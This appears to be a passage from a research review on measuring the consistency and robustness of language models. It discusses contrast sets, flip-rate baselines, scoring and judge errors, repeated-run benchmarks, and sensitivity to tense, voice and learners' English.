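The simplest remedy is to have people read the edited texts before using them. A specialised test needs expert readers, such as physicians for medical notes. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) recommends asking readers whether the changes preserve the meaning, rather than whether the two texts are "similar", because people may say yes to texts that share nearly all their words but differ in meaning.

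Automatic filters take less work. The one in *AEON* compares the meaning of the words around each edit and estimates how natural the new text is. It reduced the share of reported failures that were false alarms from 44% to 26%, and the tester still has to discard the ones that remain. Chen and Besenk's filters had a similar purpose.

Another option is to write the edits by hand and give each result its own correct answer. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues did this for ten datasets in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020). Experts, in most cases the dataset's creators, made small changes to test items that usually altered the right answer. One sentence read "Colonel Collins followed a normal progression once she was picked as a NASA astronaut." Replacing "once" with "before" reverses the order of the two events. An original and its edited versions form a contrast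 set, and a model gets credit for the set only if it answers every item correctly.

The researchers also tested themselves on four of the datasets, and nobody answered items they had written. The table compares their scores with those of strong models of the time.

| Dataset | Model, original and edited items | Sets the model got entirely right | People, original and edited items |
|---|---|---|---|
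| IMDb (film reviews) | 93.8 and 84.2 | 77.8% | 94.3 and 93.9 |
| PERSPECTRUM (for or against a claim) | 90.3 and 85.7 | 78.8% | 91.5 and 90.3 |
| Quoref (whom or what a phrase refers to) | 70.5 and 55.4 | 29.9% | 95.2 and 88.4 |
| ROPES (applying a passage to a new situation) | 47.7 and 32.5 | 17.6% | 76.0 and 73.0 |

People did equally well on both versions of the film reviews, so harder or unclear texts can't explain the model's loss of nearly ten points. On Quoref, people's scores fell by about seven points, so harder or unclear texts may explain part of the model's 15-point loss.

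Most edits took one to three minutes each, or 17 to 50 hours per thousand. Each sentence for grammatical analysis took 15 minutes, so a thousand would take 250 hours. Gardner and colleagues also note that a contrast set can show that a model lacks an ability, but not that it has one. A model that passes may still fail on edits that nobody wrote.

Invariance tests can't catch a model that gives every input the same label, but edits that should change the answer can, so testers learn more by using both. In CheckList, active and passive questions have the same meaning in one set and different meanings in another, so a model that always gave the same answer would fail one set completely.

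### Does training on the tests repair the ability?

After a test exposes a weakness, training the model on similar examples usually lowers the failure rate, but the model may only have learned to recognise the test's templates.

To separate these possibilities, Luz de Araujo and Roth trained BERT models on CheckList's tests and left some abilities out. They first trained each model on ordinary data for its task and then on a mixture of ordinary data and tests. Their score combines the pass rate on the tests, *p*, with performance on the ordinary test set, *a*:

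score = 2*pa* / (*p* + *a*)

A model scores well only if its pass rate and accuracy are both high. With a perfect pass rate and 4% accuracy, it would score about 8%. In the table, "one ability left out" means that the researchers tested each ability on a model that had not been trained on it. For the last column, they left the whole group of related abilities out of training, such as everything to do with negation.

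| Task | No training on tests | Trained on the same abilities | One ability left out | Whole group left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 72.9 | 93.9 | 90.0 | 80.4 |
| Duplicate questions | 74.7 | 94.3 | 79.2 | 75.9 |
| Reading comprehension | 67.6 | 89.8 | 68.2 | 63.5 |

Scores on all three tasks rise by about 20 points when the model has trained on the abilities being tested, even though the test sentences are new. Most of that gain carries over to an ability the model has not trained on for sentiment, but almost none does for reading comprehension. When the training leaves out a whole group of abilities, the reading comprehension score is lower than it was without the extra training. A developer who trained on the tests and then reran them would see similar progress on all three tasks.

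Training on one test can also make a model worse at another that looks similar but needs the opposite answer. "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" means the same when the names are swapped, but "Is Matthew lying to Nicole?" does not. A model trained on only one of these patterns may give the same answer for both and fail every example of the other.

Results were worst when the second stage of training left out the ordinary data. One reading model gave the exact right answer to 84.6% of ordinary questions before this training and 3.8% afterwards, though it scored very well on the tests. Some models had learned to answer with the first word of the text or a full stop. A model can easily pass an invariance test by always giving the same answer. A sentiment model trained only on invariance and directional tests labelled 95% of ordinary film reviews negative, about twice the correct share.

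Later work on larger models is more encouraging, but it also shows that a fair comparison needs a model with the same amount of ordinary training. *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (2026) measured how much of their score code-writing models lost on perturbed inputs. The average loss was 78.2% for the original models, 12.8% after ordinary training on the task and 8.2% after training on perturbed examples. Most of the improvement therefore came from ordinary training. The models trained on ordinary examples also remained the best on unperturbed inputs.

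In *Flip-Flop Consistency*, Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer consistently without using any correct answers. The method puts the same question to a model in several wordings, takes the majority answer and trains the model to give it for every wording. If no answer has a majority, it skips the question. Across 11 datasets, agreement between wordings rose by an average of 11.6 points and F1, a measure of correctness, by 8.9. Both also tended to improve on wordings and datasets not used in training. The gain in correctness matters because an earlier method of this type had made models more consistent but less accurate. However, when the majority answer is wrong, the training reinforces it, so stable wrong answers like those in Zhang, Gondara and Novikova's finance test would become harder to correct.

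With a chat model, a developer can also write the expected behaviour into the prompt without changing the model. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Functionality learning through specification instructions*, turned the abilities in four test suites into 144 short rules, such as "typos in the question are irrelevant to the answer". With the rules in their prompts, models with fewer than three billion parameters did worse on average, and larger ones did better. Some of the larger models improved even on abilities whose rule the researchers had left out, and there was less sign of overfitting to the tests than with retraining. ChatGPT improved on four of the five datasets, but no combination of model and prompt improved on all of them.

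## How is real inconsistency told apart from chance and scoring errors?

Even when every edit in a consistency test is sound, a changed answer may have nothing to do with the edit. The model might have answered differently on a second run of the original text, or the scoring program might have misread one of the answers.

### A baseline for the flip rate

The flip rate is the share of pairs, each made up of an original and its perturbed version, on which the model's answer differs. Suppose a model answers "yes" to the original question with probability *p* and to the reworded one with probability *q*. On independent runs, the two answers differ with probability

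*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)

If the rewording has no effect and the model says "yes" 90% of the time to both versions, the two answers will still differ in 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of pairs. A tester who ran each version once might blame the wording for these differences. The simplest safeguard is to run the unedited question twice and count how often those two answers differ.

This baseline varies widely between models. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) compares two runs of 14 models on 294 questions. Overall, 5.4% of the results changed between runs. Gemini 3.7 Flash had no changes, while DeepSeek V4 Flash had 32, or about 11%. A flip rate of 8% after a change of tense would therefore be good evidence of sensitivity to tense in Gemini 3.7 Flash, but no evidence of it in DeepSeek V4 Flash.

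Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, built this comparison into a test of 25 language models that judge other models' output. Each judge received every item four times, twice with one instruction and twice with a reworded one. One task was to rate how coherent a summary was on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Haiku gave the same rating 99.8% of the time when the instruction stayed the same and 79.2% of the time when it changed, so rewording lowered agreement by about 21 points. DeepSeek V4 Flash had lower agreement across the two wordings, at 61.6%, but it reached only 67.0% when the wording stayed the same. Rewording therefore lowered its agreement by about five points, and the 95% interval for that drop includes zero.

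Subtracting the baseline can also hide a real effect if the model is very noisy. Suppose a model says "yes" to the original question half the time. Its answers to two runs of that question will differ 50% of the time. If rewording raises the share of "yes" answers to 90%, which is a large effect, the original and reworded answers differ in

0.5 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 50%

of pairs, exactly as often as before. For this reason, Bellibatlu and colleagues do not interpret results from a judge that agrees with itself less than 90% of the time on a task. A tester who can afford more runs has a better option, which is to run each wording many times and compare the shares of "yes" answers directly, here 50% and 90%.

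When a model's answers don't vary between runs of the same prompt, changes between prompts are easier to interpret, but the tester still has to check whether the edit changed the task. In the gene-selection experiment described in *When Stability Fails*, Gemini gave the same list on every run of one prompt, yet its lists for two similar prompts had an overlap of only 0.15 (1 means that one list contains the other), a difference that chance can't explain. However, some of the prompts differed in whether they emphasised the size of an effect or its statistical significance, and a good analyst might also pick different genes in those two cases.

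### Trivial edits as a baseline

Repeating the original shows how much the model varies by itself, but not whether it reacts to pronouns in particular or to any change in the text. To find out, a tester can make an edit that should not matter and measure how much the results change.

*How Conservative are Language Models?* (Brandl, Cui and Søgaard, 2022) compares the effect of changing pronouns with the effect of changing punctuation. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Replacing gendered pronouns with gender-neutral ones usually lowered accuracy a little, for example from 83.3% to 81.8% for mBERT with the English pronoun "xe". Swapping full stops and exclamation marks, with the pronouns unchanged, changed accuracy by similar amounts, though the Danish pronoun "høn" had a larger effect than the punctuation. Without the punctuation test, the researchers might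 have attributed all of these losses to the pronouns.

*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) used paraphrases as the baseline. Swapping the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions changed DeepSeek-R1's answer on 14.9% of them. Keeping the gender and paraphrasing one sentence instead changed its answer on 14.1%. The difference is about seven questions, which is well within chance.

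The paraphrase has to change about as much text as the edit under test. Yang and colleagues paraphrased 100 patient descriptions to different degrees and asked Llama 3.1 8B whether the patient could manage at home. When the paraphrase changed 5% of the tokens, 6% of the answers flipped, and when it changed 60%, 14% flipped. Comparing a small edit, such as a swap of two pronouns, with a full rewrite would therefore understate the edit's effect, and comparing a large edit with a tiny paraphrase would overstate it. In their main tests, Yang and colleagues matched the share of changed tokens to within half a percentage point where the paraphrasing model could do so.

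Comparing an edited prompt with repeated runs of the original can lead to a different conclusion from comparing it with a paraphrase. Yang and colleagues made four kinds of edit to the patient descriptions and asked two Llama models three yes/no questions about each, which gave 24 combinations of edit, model and question. In 14 of them, the edit changed the answers by more than random variation would explain, but in 12 of those 14 it did not change them clearly more than a paraphrase did.

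To check that their method could detect real effects, they swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The two models changed their answers in 87% and 96% of cases, far above the baseline. To check that the method did not report effects where there should be none, they raised the patient's age by one year and asked the same question. For the smaller model, four of the five measures showed no significant effect, and the fifth was borderline.

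An edit can matter to users even if it affects the model's output no more than a paraphrase does. If a diagnosis changes when "he" becomes "she", the patient is no better off if a harmless paraphrase might have changed it too. Developers can use the comparison to decide what to fix, which in this case is the model's general instability rather than a specific response to gender. The paraphrases can also be faulty. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that even small changes to a medical text may alter its meaning, which would raise the baseline and make a real effect of gender harder to detect.

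Flip rates also miss changes in confidence. If a model's probability for "yes" falls from 95% to 85%, its most likely answer is still "yes". Yang and colleagues found in simulations that measures based on the full probabilities detected moderate effects that flip rates missed. But those measures need token probabilities, which some commercial providers don't release. CheckList counts a flip only if the probability also moves by more than 0.1. This removes some borderline flips, but it doesn't estimate how many flips would have happened without the edit.

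### Which way the answers flip

Suppose a tester edits 500 questions. The model's answer goes from right to wrong on 40 of them and from wrong to right on 20. The flip rate is 60/500 = 12%, but accuracy falls by only 20/500 = 4 percentage points because the gains offset half of the losses.

McNemar's test checks whether such an imbalance could be due to chance. It ignores the questions where correctness did not change and compares the number of losses, *b*, with the number of gains, *c*:

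(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (40 − 20)² / (40 + 20) ≈ 6.67

If gains and losses were equally likely, a value above 3.84 would occur about 5% of the time and a value above 6.67 about 1% of the time. The edit therefore probably makes the model less accurate. With 30 losses and 30 gains, the flip rate would still be 12%, but accuracy would not change and the McNemar statistic would be zero.

A McNemar statistic of zero shows that there were equally many flips in each direction, but the model can still be inconsistent. Judging whether there were too many flips requires comparing their number with the baseline. In Brandl and colleagues' test, the flips in both directions always outnumbered the net change in accuracy.

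The test also assumes that the tester did not choose questions by their results. If a model is right 90% of the time on a group of questions and the tester keeps only those it got right on the first run, about 10% of the answers will be wrong on the second run even if nothing is edited. Every change will be from right to wrong, because the tester kept no wrong answers, so the McNemar statistic will be large even if the edit has no effect. The tester can correct for this by running the original questions again, since the repeat will show the same loss.

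With more than two wordings, a tester can average over all pairs. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, wrote 12 prompts for each question and measured how often two of them led to different results. If the model is right with *k* of the 12 prompts, the disagreement is

*k*(12 − *k*) / 66

because there are 66 pairs. One failure in 12 gives 0.17, and six failures give 0.55.

This measure depends only on whether answers are right. As Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024) note in *POSIX*, it therefore can't distinguish a model that repeats one wrong answer from one that gives a new wrong answer each time. In the example with 500 questions, suppose the model also switched between wrong answers on 15 questions. Counting these switches would raise the flip rate from 12% to 15% but wouldn't affect McNemar's test. Testers should therefore report whether they counted all changes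 of answer or only changes between right and wrong.

### Right answers that the scorer marks wrong

Many reports of inconsistent models come from benchmarks that use a simple program to score answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) suspected that these programs caused much of the inconsistency. They tested seven models, the newest from April 2025, on six benchmarks. For each benchmark, they used 12 prompt templates that varied the wording of the instruction, the request for an answer or the answer format, such as whether the options had letters or numbers.

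For three multiple-choice benchmarks, the usual program takes the answer option to which the model gives the highest probability as its choice, without reading the model's written answer. This can go wrong if the model would have started its answer with other words. For open questions, the program extracts a short answer from the text or counts the words it shares with the reference answer, so it may penalise a correct answer that is worded differently. Hua and colleagues compared these methods with scoring by Gemini 2.0 Flash, a language model that received the question, the correct answer and the tested model's response and decided whether the response matched.

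On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma 2 9B scored between 25% and 90% depending on the template when scored by option probabilities. Guessing among four options would get about 25%. The standard deviation across templates was 28 points, compared with 0.5 points when the language model judge did the scoring. The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the judge's scores, which must be a mistake, because 12 scores with that range would have a standard deviation of at least 3.5 points.

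The researchers also checked whether the models ranked in the same order under each template. The table shows the average rank correlation between templates, where 1 means every template produced the same ranking. The first two columns of figures both cover the four open models for the three multiple-choice benchmarks, one open and three commercial models for NarrativeQA, and all seven models for MATH.

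| Benchmark | Simple program | Language model as judge | Judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | – |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SimpleQA | – | – | 0.81 |

The scoring method clearly matters. The first two columns are the most relevant to compare, because adding three commercial models that score well above the others makes any ranking more stable. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the ranking of the four open models still depended a good deal on the template. The MATH result shows that a program can score answers as well as a language model if it recognises equivalent answers, here by simplifying mathematical expressions before comparing them.

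Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity may be more a product of the evaluation than a flaw in the models. But standard deviations and rankings depend on total scores, in which gains and losses cancel out. Their check with human graders shows more clearly what happens to single questions. For each benchmark, people graded one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. The answers were all right or all wrong on 73% of the questions, and at least one template changed the result on the other 27%. The share of questions with uniform results ranged from 52% on GPQA Diamond to 88% on SimpleQA.

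The 27% exaggerates how often a user would notice a difference, because one deviation among 12 is enough for a question to count. The graders' results also allow an estimate for two templates. Hua and colleagues report an agreement of κ = 0.81, where

1 − κ = actual disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

When answers are marked right or wrong, the disagreement expected by chance is at most 50%. The observed disagreement was about 0.19 times the chance level, so two templates chosen at random gave different results on at most about 9% of the questions. Automatic scoring had made the inconsistency look much larger than it was, but some remained after people corrected the scores. The models always chose the most probable token, which limits random variation but does not rule it out.

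### When the judge is inconsistent

If a language model replaces the scoring program as judge, its own sensitivity to wording becomes part of the measurement. *JudgeSense* measured this sensitivity. Among judges whose results were stable enough to interpret, rewording the instruction lowered agreement by an average of 18.1 points for rating summaries, 5.7 for deciding whether a statement is true, 4.5 for choosing the better of two responses and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant of two passages. After Bellibatlu and colleagues allowed for the tendency of models from the same company to behave alike, only the drops for rating summaries and judging truth clearly exceeded two points, the smallest effect they considered important in practice.

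*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a similar result from a much smaller test. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each judged pairs of responses to ten questions, with 20 runs under each of two equivalent instructions. The response that won most runs was the same under both instructions for eight questions with GPT-4o-mini and seven with GPT-4.1-mini. Taking the majority of 20 runs removes most of the random variation, but when a judge is nearly evenly split on a question, the majority can still change by chance.

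Neither study contradicts Hua and colleagues' main result. Their judge was given the correct answer and a fixed instruction, and a second judge, GPT-4o-mini, produced nearly the same scores on ARC-Challenge. Comparing a response with a known answer is easier than rating the quality of a summary. A tester can use a language model for scoring with some confidence if the model is given a reference answer and the same instruction throughout. For ratings without a reference, the tester should measure how often the judge rates the same response differently before attributing any flips to the model under test.

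*JudgeSense* also shows how easily a faulty test can make a model look faulty. Its creators withdrew an earlier version after review because one instruction for judging facts reversed the meaning of the answers, so a judge that understood both instructions in a pair would seem to contradict itself. The better response also always came first, so a judge that always chose the first response looked perfect. The current version corrects both errors, but nobody has independently checked whether the two instructions in each of its 40 pairs ask for the same judgement.

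### All sixteen runs right

Most of the models in these experiments are now old or small. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), by a team at Google, tested current models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, on questions meant to be easy. It combined repeated runs and related questions in a single score. The benchmark has 544 prompts in 136 families of four, and 316 of the prompts include an image. Tasks include counting mugs in a picture, reversing a string of letters and recognising that an event never happened.

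Each model answered every prompt six times. If *n* is the number of runs, *c* the number that were right and C(*n*, *k*) the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*, then

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

The measure pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* runs drawn from the six is right, and pass^*k* is the chance that all of them are. For a model that is right five times out of six,

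pass@1 = 5/6 ≈ 0.83

pass@4 = 1 − 0/15 = 1

pass^4 = 5/15 ≈ 0.33

If one of six runs gives a wrong answer, only five of the 15 possible sets of four runs exclude it, so pass^4 falls to a third.

For a family, Kelly and colleagues combine the results of the four prompts, numbered *j* = 1 to 4:

family pass@*k* = 1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − pass@*k*ⱼ)

family pass^*k* = ∏ⱼ pass^*k*ⱼ

With *k* = 4, these are the chances that at least one of 16 runs is right and that all 16 are right. If a model is right every time on three prompts and five times out of six on the fourth, its family pass^4 is 0.33. If it is right five times out of six on each of the four, its family pass^4 is 0.33⁴ ≈ 0.01.

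The table shows results for eight of the 18 models, in percent, at the highest reasoning effort tested.

| Model | One run right (pass@1) | Four runs of one prompt right (pass^4) | All 16 runs right (family pass^4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.5 | 92.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 95.8 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 95.6 | 85.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 94.9 | 83.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 93.8 | 80.5 |
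| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 91.5 | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 87.8 | 63.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 52.6 | 18.6 |

The top five models scored 96% to 98% on a single run but averaged 85.8% when all 16 runs had to be right. Even the weakest models got at least one of the 16 runs right in nearly every family. Scores in the last column are uncertain by four to eight points either way, so the order of neighbouring models is often unclear.

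A large drop is inevitable when one wrong answer in 16 fails the whole family. If a model were right 97% of the time on every prompt and its errors fell at random, it would get all 16 right in 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 61% of families. The top models did much better because their errors were concentrated in a few prompts. The clearest case is GPT-6.2 Astra, which was right on 97.8% of single runs and had a 97.9% chance of at least one success in four runs. Nearly all of its errors therefore came from prompts that it got wrong every time. Across all models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from prompts that a model failed on all six runs, and the other half came from prompts with mixed results.

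### What the exam measures

Family pass^4 sometimes measures chance, sometimes sensitivity to wording and sometimes ability. The prompts in a family need not have the same answer. In one family, they ask for the colours of the second letter of every word, the third letter, every vowel and the second consonant, each in a different image. Much like the contrast sets that Gardner and colleagues wrote, these four prompts test the same skill but each have their own answer, so a model that gets one wrong has not contradicted itself.

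Some members of a family may also be harder than others. Among the top 12 models, when a family had any failures, they all came from a single prompt in 61% to 85% of cases. Different models often failed the same prompt. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. They got it wrong in 78 of 108 runs, compared with 11 wrong runs for the other three prompts combined. If each model were sensitive to wording in its own way, the failures would be more evenly spread. Kelly and colleagues had checked that the variant was unambiguous, so it probably contains a real difficulty that the other three lack.

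The error rates do not apply to ordinary use, because the researchers kept a prompt only if at least one model in a test panel failed it at least once. Sixteen of the 18 models were released after the set of prompts was complete, so the prompts were not selected for those models' errors, but these models may share weaknesses with older ones from the same companies.

The comparison with people is weaker than the benchmark's title suggests. Four people answered the original prompt of each family once, without tools, and the researchers kept only families where at least three of them were right. People answered 90.8% of those original prompts correctly, but nobody answered the variants. If people made errors independently and at the same rate on all four prompts in a family, they would get all four right in only 0.908⁴ ≈ 68% of families, even with one attempt per prompt. The benchmark therefore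 doesn't show that people would be more reliable than the best models by the same standard.

The exam is less informative about language than its size implies. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The nine best models got all 16 runs right in 83% to 97% of the families that had only text, compared with 64% to 89% of those with images. Only 18 families test reasoning and language, and GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 88.9% on them has a 95% interval from 72% to 100%. More reasoning also helped mainly with symbols and text. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its family pass^4 from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematics and algorithms, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision.

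Scoring had a modest effect. A language model graded each answer against a reference answer, as Hua and colleagues recommend. An audit by Claude Fable 5.2 found that about 3% of the answers marked wrong might have been acceptable. Refusals also counted as failures, which lowered Claude Opus 5.5's family pass^4 from 67.4% to 63.0%, even though it refused in only 1.6% of its runs.

### Is a stable answer more likely to be right?

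GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were stable, as were most of the wrong answers in Zhang, Gondara and Novikova's finance test. In that test, however, unstable answers were wrong far more often than stable ones.

Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, looked at what else stability can reveal, using seven rewordings of each mathematics problem. They changed the order of the information, for instance, or turned the problem into a dialogue or translated it into Chinese. Their consistency score is the share of the 21 possible pairs of rewordings that led to the same answer. For one problem, Qwen3-8B answered E twice and A three times, and the program found no answer in the other two responses. Two E's form one matching pair and three A's form three, so the score was

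(1 + 3) / 21 ≈ 0.19

The correct answer was E, which the model had also given for the original wording. The score is low partly because of how the two unreadable responses were scored. If both had contained an E, there would have been nine matching pairs and a score of 0.43.

In another case, the model wrongly answered D to the original but correctly answered B to all seven rewordings. The score was a perfect 1 because the rewordings all led to the same answer. A tester who trusted the original answer because of that score would have accepted an error, whereas taking the majority answer would have corrected it.

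Answers tended to be less consistent on harder problems. Bao and colleagues defined difficulty as the share of other models that got a problem wrong, and its correlation with inconsistency was 0.56 on one set of mathematics problems and 0.53 on another. Among problems the tested model had answered correctly, the correlations were still 0.55 and 0.42. An unstable answer is therefore a reason to suspect that a problem is hard, even if the answer is right. These correlations don't directly measure how well stability predicts a model's own correctness.

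The researchers also used consistency to decide which of a small model's questions to pass to the stronger GPT-5.5. They chose questions on which the small model's consistency was intermediate, leaving out the least consistent ones because a stronger model may fail on those too. When they could pass on up to 20% of the questions, this raised Phi-4's accuracy to 76.4%, compared with 72.1% when they chose questions at random, a gain of about 12 questions out of 280. For Qwen3-8B, the gain over random choice was less than one question.

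## Does behaviour change with tense, voice and sentence structure?

In CheckList's 2020 tests, BERT and RoBERTa failed most of the question pairs that differed only in voice. Those tests changed the text the model had to judge. If a model takes instructions, a tester can also keep the text the same and change the grammar of the instruction. Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2023) did this in *The language of prompting*, using 550 handwritten prompts in parallel sets that differ in one property at a time.

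| Property | Examples |
|---|---|
| Mood | "Do you find this movie review positive?" / "Tell me if you find this movie review positive." |
| Voice | "Do you find this movie review positive?" / "Is this movie review found positive?" |
| Tense | "Did you find ...", "Do you find ...", "Will you find ..." |
| Modal verb | "Can you find ...", "Might you find ...", "Must you find ..." |

The five models were LLaMA 30b, two sizes of OPT, and the same two sizes of OPT-IML, a version of OPT trained to follow instructions. Of the six datasets, two contained film reviews (IMDB and SST), two contained pairs of sentences for judging whether one follows from the other, and two contained questions with fixed answer options, including the yes/no questions of BoolQ. The researchers tried each prompt on 500 items per dataset. One would expect active, present-tense prompts to do best, since they are simple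 and common in training data. The table shows average accuracy by tense, in percent, for some combinations of model and dataset.

| Model and dataset | Past | Present | Future |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-IML 30b, IMDB | 96.1 | 89.9 | 96.2 |
| LLaMA 30b, IMDB | 94.7 | 94.4 | 93.0 |
| OPT 30b, SST | 85.8 | 79.9 | 87.4 |
| OPT 1.3b, SST | 71.1 | 88.0 | 76.6 |
| OPT-IML 30b, BoolQ | 66.4 | 67.1 | 66.9 |

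No tense was best in every case. On SST, the present tense was the worst choice for the larger OPT model but by far the best for the smaller one.

The six-point gap in the first row may be a mistake in the paper. The present-tense figure for OPT-IML 30b, 89.93%, is the same figure the paper gives for this model's question prompts when it compares moods, so someone may have copied a number into the wrong row. For the other four models, the present-tense and question figures differ by 2.5 to 21 points, and the three tenses are within 1.7 points of each other on IMDB. The gaps on SST don't have this problem.

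Results for voice and modal verbs were equally mixed. LLaMA did better with passive prompts on BoolQ (73.9% against 67.6%), but better with active ones on ARC-E, a set of science questions (75.8% against 73.0%). OPT 30b scored 82.3% on SST with "may" in the prompt and 66.0% with "might".

Leidinger and colleagues also tested whether models are more accurate on prompts with lower perplexity, meaning prompts to which the model assigns a higher probability. Across the 30 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between perplexity and accuracy ranged from −0.59 to 0.49. Prompt length and word frequency explained the differences in accuracy no better.

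Grammar may not have been the main cause either. OPT 30b averaged 79.9% on SST with the question prompts used to compare moods and 69.5% with the active prompts used to compare voices. Both sets consist of active, present-tense questions, yet their averages differ by more than the averages for the three tenses do. The scoring probably added to the variation. Leidinger and colleagues counted "yes" or "no" as the answer depending on which had the higher log-probability, and Hua and colleagues later found that this kind of scoring exaggerates sensitivity to prompts.

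### Voice and word order in newer models

Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, changed the questions themselves and tested 23 models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A program first analysed each sentence's grammar to find which changes were possible, such as turning an active sentence into a passive one, moving a question word, or turning "gave him the book" into "gave the book to him". Llama 3.3 70B then rewrote the sentence, keeping its vocabulary. In a separate test, the same model kept the structure and replaced words with synonyms.

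On MMLU, a large test of general knowledge, changing sentence structure lowered scores by an average of 1.64 percentage points, while substituting synonyms lowered them by 7.72. The structural changes lowered GPT-5-mini's score by 1.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 2.1. On SQuAD, where the model has to find the answer in a passage, the two kinds of edit lowered F1 by similar amounts (2.72 and 3.38 points).

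Kostić and colleagues conclude that models depend more on surface patterns of words than on grammar, but some of the lost accuracy may come from edits that damaged the questions. In a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the edit changed the correct option from "Hierarchy of needs", the name of his theory, to "Ladder of necessities", which is not the name of anything. If many of the edits replaced technical terms like this, damaged questions explain part of the 7.72-point loss. They could also explain the smaller loss of 1.64 points from structural edits. The models averaged about 67% on the original questions, so making two to four questions in a hundred unanswerable would be enough to cause it.

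The structural edits reduced accuracy more for larger models than for smaller ones on MMLU (the correlation between model size and accuracy loss was 0.72), but less on SQuAD (−0.79). The MMLU result is partly an artefact, because models that already score near chance have little accuracy to lose. Llama 3.2 1B scored 25.7% on the original questions, which is near chance, and lost only 0.1 points.

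These are net losses, so they don't show how many answers changed. *Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs* (2026) reports both the net loss and the share of answers that changed for Qwen 2.5 7B on 1,000 questions. The edits switched between active and passive, inserted relative clauses and moved phrases. Accuracy fell 3.9 points, from 76.2% to 72.3%, while 8.1% of the answers changed. Ordinary extra training did not reduce that share, but adding a component that gives the model each sentence's grammatical structure reduced it to 1.7%.

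GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 are among the strongest models in tests of this kind, though both are now some way behind the leaders. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) edited six multiple-choice benchmarks. For each type of edit, they took a model's score on the edited version of each benchmark where it did worst, then averaged across the benchmarks. Paraphrasing, which included changes of sentence structure, lowered Opus 4.5's score by only 0.4 points and GPT-5's by 5.7. Typos, altered spacing and similar damage to words lowered their scores by 6.5 and 9.3 points respectively.

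GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might have done better with more. Romanou and colleagues ran each version once, so random variation is mixed in with the effect of the edits, and picking the worst version makes this worse. Bad edits are less of a concern, as 99.8% of the edited questions they checked kept all the crucial information. But GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues suggest that its standardised wording may have made some questions easier.

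### Wrong endings, learners' English and dialect

All the edits so far produce correct standard English, which many users don't write. *It's Morphin' Time! Combating Linguistic Discrimination with Inflectional Perturbations* (2020) presented Morpheus, a program that changes only the endings of words. It turned "When is the suspended team scheduled to return?" into "When are the suspended team schedule to returned?", and a model that had correctly answered "2018" found no answer. *A Representation Level Analysis of NMT Model Robustness to Grammatical Errors* (2025) explains that Morpheus goes through the nouns, verbs and adjectives and picks the endings that most harm the model's performance. Its results therefore show how badly a model can do, but they show little about the errors that learners make most often.

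Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, studied which features of learners' English affect how well models answer. They took requests that people had written to chatbots in Chinese and had a language model translate each one into English several times. The translations varied in content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar, and mechanics such as spelling and punctuation, each on a scale from 1 to 4. The researchers gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 open models, and another language model rated the answers from 1 to 5.

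The models did not copy spelling and grammar mistakes into their answers. One extra point for a request's content, mechanics, grammar or vocabulary went with an answer rated 0.04 to 0.14 points higher, with larger increases for content and mechanics. A model ten times as large scored about 0.21 points higher. When Zhou and colleagues compared requests with similar meanings, better grammar went with slightly worse answers.

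The result for content is hard to interpret as inconsistency. The instructions for the lowest level of content asked for vague or off-topic ideas, and a vague request gives any reader less to work with. The ratings are also rough, with a correlation of 0.55 between the language model's scores and those of two people. The finding about grammar is more useful here, as it suggests that these models can usually work out what a learner means despite mistakes.

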